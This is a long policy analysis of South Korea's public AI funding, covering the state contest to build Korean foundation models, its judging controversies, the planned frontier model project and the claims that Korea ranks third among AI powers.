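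Tax law may be worth more to investors than either AI statute, because on a project costing tens of trillions of won even a small change in the tax credit rate would outweigh any saving on parking spaces. A draft rule from the finance ministry, open for comment in autumn 2025, would add data centres that mainly provide AI services to the facilities for "national strategic technology", a category with larger tax credits. The science ministry wanted AI infrastructure to be treated like semiconductors, but in April 2026 the finance ministry was still trying to limit the benefit.

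The government does not expect the Data Centre Special Act to be enough for projects on this scale. On 10 August 2026, two months after the Act was promulgated, the president's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, announced plans for another special law before the end of the year. According to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, the law would create investment zones for the megaprojects, shorten permitting and environmental assessments, and speed up the power lines, water supply, roads, housing and schools for the new sites.

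## Public money and the Korean model project

Article 37 is the only article of the AI Basic Act devoted to funding. ITIF summarises it as requiring the government to secure money for the industry, so that research, infrastructure and other plans are adequately funded.

Article 37 imposes a duty but sets no amount, share of the budget or deadline. A government that halved its AI spending could still say the remaining half was adequate. The article is mainly useful to science ministry officials, who can quote it when they ask the budget ministry for money. It does not bind the National Assembly, which votes on the budget.

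Ministries prepared the 2026 budget before the Act took effect, so the 2027 budget is the first they have drawn up under Article 37. Whether the article protects funding will probably not be clear until a year when public finances are tight.

### Counting the AI budget

AI spending has risen quickly, but the published figures measure different things. The table draws on ITIF's totals, a joint ministry plan of 15 April 2025, the 2026 total given earlier, and a Korea Herald report on the 2027 request, *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026).

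| Year | AI funding | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.3 trillion won | All ministries |
| 2025 | 1.8 trillion won | Supplementary budget, as proposed in April |
| 2026 | 10.1 trillion won | All ministries, as proposed in September 2025 |
| 2026 | 9.9 trillion won | All ministries, 741 projects |
| 2027 | 9.4 trillion won | The science ministry's request alone |

ITIF says the budget more than tripled from 2025 to 2026, but does not say whether the 2025 figure of 3.3 trillion won includes the supplementary budget. If it doesn't, the government planned to spend about 5.1 trillion won in 2025, and the 2026 budget is only about twice as large.

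Ministries also apply the "AI budget" label to their own projects. It covers GPUs, model development, grants for startups and help for factories that want to use AI. Some of the growth may be existing spending that has been relabelled, such as the industry ministry's reorganised research.

Bae has compared the government's AI budget to the investment of a single big American technology company, according to The Investor, a Korean business news site. The comparison understates the gap, because the largest American companies each invest many times the 2026 budget in a year.

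The 2027 figure covers only one ministry, so it can't be compared with the earlier ones. Half of it, 4.7 trillion won, is for one new project to build a frontier model. The amounts reported so far are the ministry's requests, which the Assembly can cut. The constitution requires the Assembly to vote on the budget by 2 December, 30 days before the financial year begins, but the vote is often late.

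### The National Growth Fund

The largest sum of public money for AI is in the National Growth Fund, which is separate from the yearly AI budget. The fund is to provide 150 trillion won over five years for strategic industries, and the government's September 2025 plan assigned about 30 trillion won of that to AI. Half of the fund's money is public, and the other half is supposed to come from banks and private investors.

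The 30 trillion won goes to loans and equity stakes, such as the fund's stake in the company building the National AI Computing Center, rather than grants. The fund expects most of its money back, so it suits data centres and chip factories better than research that may never earn anything.

The National Growth Fund's legal basis is a separate law from the AI Basic Act. MLex's *South Korea approves plan to sharply raise financial support for AI sector* (2025) reports that the Assembly amended the Korea Development Bank Act on 27 August 2025. The amendment raised the state bank's capital ceiling by 50% and authorised a fund to offer cheap loans to "advanced and strategic industries". This new fund supplies the public half of the National Growth Fund. The amendment passed almost five months before the AI Basic Act took effect.

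### How the Korean model project works

The Korean model project pays selected teams to build foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Korean newspapers call the project *dokpamo*, a contraction of its Korean name.

The project began under the previous government. On 20 February 2025 Yoo Sang-im, then the science minister, presented a plan for AI computing and models to the committee that later became the Council. According to the plan, Korean models were still more than a year behind American ones, and the country had far too little computing power to build advanced models. The plan also cited the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap model had surprised the industry a month earlier.

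The April plan set aside 157.6 billion won to rent 2,000 GPUs from private owners for the project, then called WBL, for "World Best LLM". Lee Jae-myung's government kept the project after the June election. In August 2025 the science ministry chose the five teams, each a consortium led by a company.

The ministry gives the teams computing power, data and money. In July 2026 Bae said the support for each developer was equivalent to about 500 to 735 GPUs, according to *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026).

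The teams compete in rounds, and the weakest are eliminated. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), a state agency, organises the judging with the ministry. The final two teams are due to be chosen at the end of 2026, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026).

| Stage | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First selection | August 2025 | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI join |
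| Round one | January 2026 | Naver Cloud and NC AI leave |
| Extra call | Early 2026 | Motif Technologies joins |
| Round two | August 2026 | Motif leaves |
| Round three | Due at the end of 2026 | Two of the remaining three win |

Two of the most powerful people in AI policy came from companies that entered the contest. Bae came from LG AI Research, which is still competing, and Ha Jung-woo came from Naver Cloud, which was eliminated in the first round. The ministry uses outside judges, and there is no evidence that either man influenced the results, but these ties give the ministry a good reason to publish more about its scoring.

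### What "from scratch" means

The teams have to build their models "from scratch", which means starting with random weights and doing all the training themselves. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold nearly everything a model has learned. A cheaper method is to download weights that another company has published and train them further.

The requirement is meant to limit dependence on foreign companies and build expertise in training models. A developer that builds on a foreign company's published weights may become dependent on that company, which can attach licence conditions to the weights or stop releasing new versions. A team that has only adapted someone else's model may not know how to train the next one.

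Around New Year 2026, developers began examining the teams' published models. Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the Korean company Sionic AI, accused Upstage of deriving its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage showed its training records at a public session, and Ko apologised. Critics also found that Naver Cloud's model used Alibaba's Qwen image encoder, which turns images into a form the language model can process. Naver argued that the encoder was replaceable and that the company had built the core of the model itself.

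On 15 January the ministry ruled that Naver Cloud had not met the originality requirement. NC AI was eliminated because of its score. The ministry treated training from newly initialised weights as the minimum for an original model. It allowed open-source software and published designs, which every team uses. That requirement is reasonable, but the ministry would have avoided much of the argument by stating it clearly before the teams spent months training.

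The ministry opened an extra place rather than continue with three teams, and gave it to Motif, a startup. That decision came up in the Assembly's annual audit of government in October. 최 (2026) reported in *독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여* that five of the eight judges for the extra place had judged the project before, three of them in round one.

Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and experienced judges can compare teams more consistently, but NIPA had many other evaluators to choose from. Over five years it had 7,521 registered evaluators across all its programmes, and 57% of them never judged anything. The busiest tenth of those who did handled 38% of the evaluations. NIPA's president, Park Yun-kyu, promised to look at the problem again.

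### Why the benchmark leader lost

The ministry announced the second-round results on 18 August 2026. Motif had the best score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international measure that combines several tests, and was the only team to go out. Two days later the ministry published more detail, which 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, set out:

| Part of the score | Maximum | Average | Best |
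|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 9.48 | Motif, 11.9 |
| Korean benchmark, including language, maths and safety | 15 | 13.05 | SK Telecom, 13.4 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | LG AI Research, 29.5 |
| 49 heads of AI startups | 15 | 10.53 | SK Telecom, 11.6 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | LG AI Research, 7.6 |

Upstage advanced without winning any of the five parts. For each part, the ministry published only the winner's score and the average, so outsiders cannot calculate the teams' totals.

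Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said Motif's model had done notably well on global benchmarks but worse than the other models on usability, which carried considerable weight (quoted in 정현정, 2026, *독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*).

Motif's model scored 47.4 on the index. A quarter of that is 11.85, so the ministry seems to have converted index scores directly into points out of 25. The other three teams averaged about 8.7 points, so Motif's large lead on the index was worth only about three points in the contest.

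The user tests could easily cancel that out. 안 (2026) reported in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)* that first and fourth place were 5.0 points apart in the user tests, 4.0 in the benchmarks and 2.4 in the expert scores. The user tests separated the teams most, although they carried only a quarter of the marks. The experts had 35 marks to give but hardly distinguished between the teams.

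This is a weak basis for ending a team's funding. The largest gap came from the impressions of 234 people, 49 of whom controlled more marks than the other 185 together. A different group might have ranked the teams differently. Usability does matter, since a model that people dislike using won't replace a foreign one.

Motif first accepted the result, but nine days later it filed an objection while saying it would not take part in round three (유, 2026, *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*). 유 suggests that the company was thinking of its future business, which would make sense for a startup that has to sell a model the government has just rejected.

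Four experts interviewed after the round wanted clearer tests (서, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*). Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University wanted specific targets set in advance. Park Seung-hee, an executive at an AI data company, pointed out that people using a chatbot judge its interface and tools as well as the model. Ahn Kwang-sup of Sejong University wanted more varied benchmarks, because developers can train a model to do well on a familiar test.

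Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University proposed measuring usability by response time, running costs and results in real workplaces. He also wanted to limit the weight of a global index to 20 or 30%, so that the state would not spend its budget trying to climb a foreign leaderboard. The Artificial Analysis index already had a weight of 25%, within his limit, and the team that scored highest on it lost.

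The rules may change again. On 19 August 유 reported that Ryu was reconsidering the contest itself, because choosing the best Korean team does not produce a model that can compete abroad. The ministry promised the three remaining teams more of Nvidia's B200 GPUs and said it was discussing a new kind of support with other ministries.

### The 4.7 trillion won frontier project

That support turned out to be a second project. On 8 September 2026, officials said the ministry planned to put 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) into a Korean model as good as the best in the world. The Korea Herald reported that the money would go into a separate fund and that the ministry had not yet settled the details, presumably including who will build the model.

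Bae had estimated in July that a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs, costing around 3.5 trillion won for the hardware alone. That is at least 13 times as many chips as any Korean team was getting, and each is more powerful. If the estimate is right, the 4.7 trillion won would leave 1.2 trillion won for researchers, data, electricity and everything else.

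The new project will run alongside the existing one. Bae told the Assembly on 6 October that one reason for the new project was the scale of the American push, which he said was several times more ambitious than Korea's original targets (Lee Min-hyung, 2026, *Korea has no plans to follow US push to replace term AI*).

The new request of 4.7 trillion won is about 30 times the 157.6 billion won that the April 2025 plan set aside for renting GPUs. A government can spread the smaller sum over several teams and accept that some will fail, but with 4.7 trillion won it will probably have to choose one team or combine several. The contest has not settled which team that should be, because it removed the team that led on benchmarks.

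### AI for All

The government also wants the public to use Korean models. It plans a free, unlimited chatbot called "AI for All". On 13 July 2026, it opened the competition to run the service. Under the timetable reported by 정, the ministry would choose a provider in August, begin a public trial in late September and launch the full service before the end of the year.

By early December there was no public sign of a full launch, but the ministry's deadline was still almost four weeks away.

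The chatbot is supposed to tell people which government benefits they qualify for and apply on their behalf. From 2027 the ministry wants to turn it into a personal agent that can carry out tasks. The Investor reports that it will have versions for older people and others who find digital services difficult, and will be free through 2028.

Koreans can already use limited free versions of foreign chatbots, so making the Korean service free may not be enough to attract them. Help with benefits is more promising, because it depends on links with government systems that a foreign company would struggle to get. The service would also give the Korean models real users, and a trial with 185 people is no substitute for that. The government's June 2026 science and technology plan aims to raise the share of people who have used AI services from 44.5% to at least 70% (이, 2026, *AI 3대 강국·R&D 200조 투자…제6차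 과기기본계획 확정*).

The main basis for the "AI for All" service is the budget. The closest provision in the AI Basic Act is Article 17-2, but it covers help with costs for particular groups, and the service is meant for everyone.

### The case for national models

The argument for spending public money on Korean models holds only if foreign companies or governments could cut off access to their models, South Korea can build an adequate substitute, and the substitute is worth its cost.

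The best evidence for the first is the export control that the United States placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026. Nam reported that Ha cited it at a press conference on 31 August and warned that such controls could return at any time. Bae expects governments to control the best models more tightly, and called those models "almost like nuclear weapons".

The June control shows that the risk is real, even for an American ally. But it applied to one of the most capable models, so it is better evidence that Korea could lose access to the best AI than that it could lose access to AI in general. A Korean company that has downloaded an open model's weights also keeps them, whatever a foreign government later decides. Bae's answer is that new open models could stop becoming available. He said the United States had moved from open models towards closed ones and that China might follow.

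Building a model at home would also leave South Korea dependent on American chips. Bae's estimate assumes 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Washington could restrict those too. Chips already in Korean data centres would keep working, but the country would need new ones for each generation of models. The hope in the April 2025 plan was that Korean chips would make up as much as half of those in the National AI Computing Center by 2030. Until Korean chips can train a frontier model, a "sovereign" model would make the country only partly independent.

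Whether a substitute is feasible depends on what it has to replace, and a useful one does not have to be the best model in the world. The existing teams have built usable models, and the ministry said Motif's model came close to those of the world's leading companies on some difficult coding and agent tests. Bae believes Korean developers can adapt existing models to find security weaknesses, and planned to have a version in use in the public sector by the end of 2026.

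Matching the most advanced models is much harder. Bae himself said the computing available to the Korean teams was "still far from enough", and that they also needed talent and data. The 4.7 trillion won would help with computing, but researchers are harder to obtain than chips, and South Korea has been losing AI specialists to other countries. American companies will also have improved their models by the time a Korean one is ready. The money makes an attempt possible, but there is not yet much evidence that it would succeed.

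Ahn Cheol-soo disagrees most with the third premise, that the result is worth the money. Ahn, an opposition member of the Assembly from the People Power Party and a former software entrepreneur, sponsored some of the earliest AI bills. He told the Asia Business Daily on 28 July 2026 that South Korea was too far behind the United States and China in talent and capital to compete with them directly. He would use open-source and foreign models to build specialised products in manufacturing, medicine, robotics and culture, where Korean companies and institutions have data that others lack.

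Ahn cites the personal computer as a precedent. South Korea never produced its own DOS or Windows, but Korean developers built successful products on top of them, including the Hangul word processor, the search company Naver and Ahn's own antivirus program, V3. The comparison is good for ordinary commercial software but weaker for the problem that worries Ha, since the United States did not stop Koreans from using Windows. A hospital system built on a foreign model could stop working if the model's supplier had to withdraw it.

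Before Ahn's interview, at a press conference marking the government's first year, Bae acknowledged that Korean policy had concentrated on existing strengths such as chips, manufacturing and robots. He said general services now needed models as capable as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and that South Korea should try to build them.

This answers only part of Ahn's argument. It explains why a weak general model would be a poor basis for a public chatbot, but not why the government has to build a strong one instead of buying access to one and keeping a less capable domestic model in reserve. Ahn agrees that South Korea should keep core AI technology and knowledge, but he objects to concentrating the country's resources on a race to build its own models.

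His objection is therefore much stronger against the frontier project than against the original one. Supporting a few teams with several hundred GPUs each is a fairly cheap way to keep people who can train large models in the country. The frontier project would cost about six times as much as all 229 AX Sprint products, and its model could still be out of date on release. To justify the project, the government would have to show that neither a nearly-as-good Korean model nor several foreign suppliers would be enough during a cut-off. It has not yet published such a comparison.

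Ha supports Korean frontier models but has also called for a review. At the August press conference he asked whether the existing project was "staying true to its original purpose" and whether it was still viable. He wanted the Council's experts to find its weaknesses, and was open to a new frontier project or some other form. The ministry announced the 4.7 trillion won eight days later. A review had very little time to influence that decision, but it could still affect how the ministry chooses a builder and what it does with the losing teams' work.

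### Does the project need the Act?

The government did not need the AI Basic Act to run the Korean model project. The ministry had funded the project, chosen the teams and finished the first round before the Act took effect. It used the budget and the government's existing powers to fund research.

The Act now covers the project. Article 13 lets the government support AI development, and securing Korean models is one of the 12 fields in the National AI Strategy Committee's (국가인공지능전략위원회) master plan, which Article 6 requires. But Korean models also appear in the June 2026 science and technology plan, which is based on an older law. So the ministry could keep paying the teams even if the Assembly repealed the AI Basic Act.

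The frontier project may need new legislation. Under the National Finance Act, the government can set up a formal public fund only by statute, and the AI Basic Act does not create one for building models. If the ministry wants such a fund, the Assembly will have to pass or amend a law as well as approve the money. A separate programme within the budget would need only the yearly vote.

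## What "top three" means and where Korea ranks

The top-three goal is older than the AI Basic Act, and its deadline has moved. President Yoon's National AI Committee set the deadline as 2027 at its first meeting, on 26 September 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. At the same meeting, the government promised to get the Act passed by the end of 2024. It also wanted 15 times as much computing power, which officials equated with 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Companies offered to invest 65 trillion won in AI between 2024 and 2027.

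Bae gave a slightly longer timeline. On 25 June 2025, while still the nominee for science minister, he said Korea would reach the goal "within the next two to three years", Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyunghoon, Minister of Science Nominee* reported. That would be between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The February 2026 master plan gives a later date, 2030, but only for "AI technology", in its recommendation to found a superintelligence institute. The plan's summary gives no date for the wider vision of a leap into the top three AI powers. The government can therefore choose its deadline, whether it wants to announce success or put it off.

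In January 2026 ministers were also aiming for a place among the top five powers in science and technology. Bae said achieving both goals would need "far greater speed", according to Financial News' *Government Launches Cross-Ministerial AX Council* (2026).

### What would count as third

In the same remarks of June 2025, before he took office, Bae said the country should start by defining "top three". He offered part of a definition, saying he wanted Korea to be "close behind the first and second". But he also said that a country in third place would still be a very long way behind the United States and China, which is hard to reconcile with that goal.

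The Act doesn't mention a ranking, and the master plan's summary doesn't make clear what "top three" means. In its recommendation on GPUs, the plan describes 50,000 as too few for a top-three country but doesn't give a number that would be enough.

Outside experts don't have a standard definition either. Sha Sajadieh, who runs Stanford University's yearly AI Index, told ZDNet Korea in September 2026 that the index has no overall country ranking and that a country's place depends on whether one looks at technology, talent, investment or industry. She put South Korea in the leading group. *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also counts manufacturing, supply chains and governance as part of the competition.

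### The narrower targets

The master plan also has several more specific goals, most of them rankings too.

| Target | Deadline | How anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| First in physical AI | 2030 | No measure given |
| Top three in humanoid robots | 2028 | Sales, robots in use or technical ability could give different answers |
| First in global manufacturing | 2030 | No measure given |
| At least 10% of the world market for system chips, up from about 3% | 2030 | Market share |

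Physical AI means AI that controls robots, vehicles and other machines. System chips process data, whereas memory chips, South Korea's great strength, store it. The manufacturing target presumably refers to using AI in factories, because China manufactures far more overall than South Korea does.

South Korea has a good starting point in physical AI. It has 1,220 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, the highest density in the world, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in EconoTimes' *South Korea Targets Top-Three AI Status as Model Output Trails Rivals* (2026). But robot density doesn't measure AI use, because an industrial robot can repeat a programmed movement without any AI. The Council wrote in the master plan that Korea was still poorly equipped to lead in physical AI, with too little investment and no strategy shared by the ministries.

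It will also be hard to tell who is first. Sajadieh told 김 that existing indicators don't separate countries' AI and hardware abilities finely enough, and that Stanford plans to add measures for physical AI. The chip target is much better because it will be clear whether Korea has met it. It could prove too ambitious, since it requires Korean companies to more than triple their share in about four years.

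### The "clear third" of August 2026

The strongest evidence for the government came on 26 August 2026, when Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind the index in the Korean model project, announced that South Korea was a "clear third" in AI, behind the United States and China.

The version of the index used in August combined nine tests into one score out of 100. According to iNews24, they covered:

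- tasks from real occupations
- the use of software tools in banking
- work in a computer's command line
- scientific programming
- reasoning in physics
- very hard academic questions (two tests)
- factual accuracy, including how often a model makes things up
- understanding long documents

None of the nine was specifically about Korean. Edaily also pointed out that a single score leaves out much of what customers care about, such as price, speed and reliability in service.

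Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026) reported the Korean scores. Motif 3, from the startup that the science ministry had dropped from its contest eight days earlier, scored 47. Upstage's Solar Pro 4 scored 42, SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 35 and LG's K-Exaone 2.0 scored 31. The top two scores were the highest in the world for models made outside the United States and China.

That is a real and recent achievement. Upstage's previous model, Solar Pro 3, scored only 14, according to Artificial Analysis' *Korean AI lab Upstage has released Solar Pro 4* (2026). Solar Pro 4 matched Inkling, a model from the well-funded American startup Thinking Machines.

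The index ranks models, however, and Motif 3 was only tenth in the world by Edaily's account. Artificial Analysis placed Korea third as a country, largely because of the number of Korean companies with competitive models, including KT and Trillion Labs, which were outside the contest by then. It credited local talent, public investment and the incentives of the Korean model project. The ministry had asked Artificial Analysis to test the contestants, so it wasn't a completely detached observer. There is no sign that this affected the scores, but it is a reason to give the scores more weight than the praise.

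Ha Jung-woo went further, saying Korea had overtaken the United States to come second in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Kim, 2026, *AAII*). The claim holds up fairly well. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, called Motif 3 the best open model from outside China. They put it comfortably ahead of the models they considered the best American ones, Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. But the strongest American developers sell access to their best models instead of releasing them, so Korea was ahead in a category where the United States was not making much effort.

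### How far behind the leaders

In August, the best Korean model, Motif 3, was 16 points behind the leading American model, which was made by Anthropic and scored 63. It was at least six points behind the best Chinese model, since Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reported scores of 53 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. He also reported 52 for Qwen 3.8 27B, a small Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters, or weights. Motif 3 has 314 billion, although it uses only 13 billion at a time.

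The latest scores look far worse. Eastmoney's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能 实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* (2026), relaying a report by the Korean trade publication The Elec, lists the results on 2 December 2026. By then Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of its index.

| Model | August 2026 (version 4.1.1) | 2 December 2026 (version 5.0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American model | 63 | 66 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
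| Leading Chinese models | At least 53 | At least 40 |
| Motif 3 | 47 | Not listed |
| Solar Pro 4 (Upstage) | 42 | 14 |
| Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro (KT) | Not yet released | 11 |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 35 | 9 |
| K-Exaone (LG) | 31 | 8 |

On these figures the best listed Korean model is 52 points behind the American leader and at least 26 behind the best Chinese one.

The two columns are not directly comparable because the tests changed, which is why Solar Pro 4's score fell by two-thirds in under four months. Scores had dropped after an earlier change too. According to Asia Business Daily's *Korean Models Stand Out in the Era of Sovereign AI*, Solar Pro 2 scored 58 on an earlier version in 2025 and ranked 12th among all models. Its successor later scored 14.

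Comparing models within each version is fairer. Solar Pro 4 had two-thirds of the leader's score in August and about a fifth in December. Part of the drop comes from newer American models. The rest suggests that Korean models do worse on the new version's tests. 김 (2026), in *아티피셜 애널리시스 "한국 AI 강점, 오픈웨이트·제조업…AGI도 키워야"*, reported that George Cameron, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, said in September that the index now included office work such as writing emails, making presentations and analysing spreadsheets. If the new tests are closer to what companies pay for, the August scores understated the gap.

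The December figures don't show whether Korea is still third. They don't include Motif 3, and Eastmoney reports that the models with 40 points or more come "mainly" from American and Chinese companies. One strong model from another country would put Korea fourth on this measure, unless Motif 3 also does well on the new version.

The government has made a much more flattering comparison, saying that its free chatbot, AI for All, due to launch on 15 December, performs at 90% of the level of paid foreign services. This could be true even with low index scores, because most people ask a chatbot fairly easy questions. The service can also use foreign models for up to 20% of usage, since the three groups building it must use their own Korean models for at least half and other Korean models for at least another 30%. But an unnamed industry source made the fair point to The Elec that nobody could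 assess the claim until the government published the services it had compared, the tests and the share of foreign models.

American models hold the top five places in Artificial Analysis' *Korean Language* ranking, so it offers little evidence that Korean developers have an advantage in their own language. The top five models came out before the Korean releases of summer 2026, so the order may have changed.

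### Counting notable models

Ministers also like to cite the AI Index as evidence. In April 2026 the science ministry announced that Korea ranked third for "notable" models released in 2025, with five, behind the United States with 50 and China with 30. Digital Today reported that Korea had risen from fourth and overtaken Canada and France, among others.

Later counts are higher, but Korea still ranks third. *美中稱霸全球AI市場 韓國K-AI四大企業競逐核心模型* (吳, 2026) lists 59 models for the United States, 35 for China and eight for Korea, and Bae also gave Korea's total as eight in May. The extra models were probably added to the list after the first count.

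Stanford counts models by country from a list kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Each model counts once, however good it is. A country can therefore rise in the ranking without getting closer to the best models, as long as its developers release enough models that Epoch AI considers important. The Korean entries that Asia Business Daily named were all from LG, and one was a specialised model for reading pathology images.

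The model counts below the top two are also very small. The previous year's index listed only one Korean model, LG's Exaone 3.5, and Korea still came fourth. Because only a handful of models separate these places, one productive laboratory can change a country's rank.

The number of models is also a poor measure of independence, which is much of the reason the government wants Korean models. Korean developers built nearly half of the AI models they released in 2026 on Chinese technology, mostly Alibaba's, according to a study reported in *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026). The models in the state contest, by contrast, had to be trained from scratch.

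### Investment and computing power

South Korea compares least favorably on private AI investment. In 2025, this totaled about $1 billion in South Korea, $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, according to AI Index figures cited by 吳.

The Korean figure probably understates what companies spend. Korean companies had offered 65 trillion won (about $43 billion) over four years, or nearly $11 billion a year. They may have fallen short, but more likely Stanford's measure leaves out much of what large companies spend on their own chips and data centres. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, Korea would still be below China and far below the United States.

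Computing power is harder to rank, because companies keep much of it private and governments often quote future totals. Kan and colleagues expect Korea's planned data centres to reach 8.4 GW by 2029 and consider the timetable aggressive but achievable. They had already identified three active sites with a planned total of 4.4 GW. But they expect the owners to sell much of the capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI. Computing power used to train or run American models would then count towards Korea's total in a ranking of data centres.

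Korea's dependence on American chips is also likely to last. Korean designers such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI are making progress, but Kan and colleagues judge that they are well behind Nvidia and AMD in scale, software and availability.

### Research, talent and use

South Korea does best in research. The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* (2026) reports that Stanford placed it first in AI patents per head. IMD, a Swiss business school, also placed it first in research and development spending as a share of the economy in its November 2026 ranking, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea ranks 10th place in global AI, digital competitiveness* (2026).

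Both measures adjust for size, which helps Korea, with about 52 million people, in comparisons with the United States or China. That is reasonable for judging effort, but a frontier model needs a certain number of researchers and chips whatever the country's size, so ranking first per head doesn't mean Korea has enough of either. Patents also record what companies have claimed as inventions, which can differ a lot from what they can build.

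Korea's record on AI talent is mixed. Sajadieh counts the training of skilled people among the country's strengths, while the Council has found that more AI specialists leave than arrive. The government's June 2026 science and technology plan sets a numerical target instead of a rank, aiming to raise the number of globally influential researchers in Korea from 76 to more than 100, according to 이. The target covers science as a whole, so the government could meet it without adding any AI researchers.

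IMD ranked Korea eighth for use of AI, in what the ministry called the "AI adaptation" index. IMD's overall ranking combines this index with categories such as research spending and technology infrastructure. Korea came tenth of 70 countries overall, up from 18th the year before, and third for technology infrastructure and efficiency. The United States was first, Singapore second, China seventh and Japan 19th.

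The government can't mean this ranking when it talks about coming third behind the United States and China, because China ranks below third in it. The ranking reflects how well a country puts digital technology to use across its economy. Singapore may well do that better than China, but few people would call it a greater AI power.

### Korea's rank by measure

Putting the results side by side shows how much depends on the choice of measure.

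| Measure | Korea's place | Korea's figure | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents per head (Stanford, 2026) | 1st | – | – |
| Research spending as a share of the economy (IMD, November 2026) | 1st | – | – |
| Industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers | 1st | 1,220 | – |
| Best open-weight model (August 2026) | 2nd | 47 | China ahead, US behind |
| Best model of any kind (August 2026) | 3rd | 47 | US 63, China at least 53 |
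| Notable models released in 2025 | 3rd | 5, later 8 | US 50, later 59; China 30, later 35 |
| AI adaptation (IMD) | 8th | – | – |
| Digital and AI competitiveness (IMD) | 10th of 70 | – | US 1st, Singapore 2nd, China 7th |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | Not ranked here | About $1 billion | US $285.9 billion, China $12.4 billion |

Depending on the measure, the table could support a claim that Korea had already beaten the goal, just met it or missed it badly. Ministers most often quote the two measures that put Korea third. These are reasonable choices, since both concern models, which most people think of when they compare AI powers. But they measure what Korean developers have released, and are much weaker evidence of whether Korean companies and public bodies benefit from it.

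If third place on either measure is enough, the government has already reached its goal, more than a year before Yoon's deadline. On 25 August 2026 Bae told the cabinet that Korea had secured its place among the top three, according to Money Today's *Bae Kyung-hoon on South Korea's 'Top 3' AI Status*. A day later, after the Artificial Analysis announcement, he congratulated researchers and companies but said "we still have a long way to go" before the country could be satisfied with third. He wanted better models and AI tools that industry and the public use widely.

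### Third place and a very large gap

The main objection to the goal is that a country can rank third and still be far behind the leader, and Bae's caution partly answers it. The best Korean model was 16 points behind in August, and the best one listed in December was 52 points behind. A hospital or an army that loses access to an American model will care about how well the replacement works and very little about how many countries have a worse one.

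The government's main response is to spend more, through the frontier project planned for 2027. According to Kim, the Korean models have roughly 300 to 750 billion parameters, while the largest foreign ones have several trillion. This gap gives an idea of how much more computing a Korean team would need, though size alone doesn't determine quality, as Motif showed by beating two much larger Korean models.

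He also replies that the project was never meant to produce one national champion, and that he wants several companies to compete and improve. This fits the August verdict well, since Artificial Analysis based it on the number of good developers. But for work that needs the best model available, four companies with a fifth of the leader's score are no substitute for one near the top.

Cameron offers a better defence. He accepts that Korean models are less capable than the best American and Chinese ones, but says the cost of completing a task can differ more than a hundredfold between models. A company can also run an open-weight model on its own machines and adapt it to its work. For a factory with confidential production data, that could matter more than 20 points on an index. The argument is a good one, even though he made it at an LG event and it suits LG.

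The December results weaken it, though. Eastmoney reports that Solar Pro 4 took an average of 50 minutes to finish a task, against 6.8 minutes for similar models. KT's new model generated almost four times as much text as was typical for its class during the tests, and scored 11, while the middle of the class scored 31. Models like these would have trouble competing on efficiency.

Sajadieh and Cameron disagree somewhat about what Korea should do. Sajadieh sees scale as Korea's greatest barrier and recommends specialised models for fields such as manufacturing, defence and science, instead of racing to build the largest general model. Cameron also favours manufacturing, but says Korea must keep developing general models because the specialised ones depend on them. If Sajadieh is right, the most useful measure of success would be how well Korean AI works in a shipyard or a chip factory, and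 neither of the rankings that ministers quote measures that.

### A rank depends on other countries

The second objection is that Korea's rank depends partly on other countries. Korea could improve every year and still fall to fourth because another country improved faster, or rise because a rival had a bad year. Ranks can also change quickly, as in IMD's table, where Canada fell from first to fifth in a single year while the United States rose from fourth to first.

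Korea's place in the model rankings may be especially easy to lose. Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif spent only about $15 million on computing for Motif 3, including experiments. The company had fewer than 30 people, had raised $17 million and used 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Kan and colleagues conclude that every major country could afford a model like this. Canada or France could pay for several such attempts. Their conclusion was meant as praise for Motif, but it is slightly worrying for a government that aims to stay ahead of other major countries.

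Kan and colleagues think Motif may have to leave Korea to find money and chips, now that it has lost state support. Without Motif, Korea would still have had the best model outside the United States and China in August, but with 42 points instead of 47. Its claim to second place in open-weight models would have been much weaker, because Solar Pro 4 isn't open.

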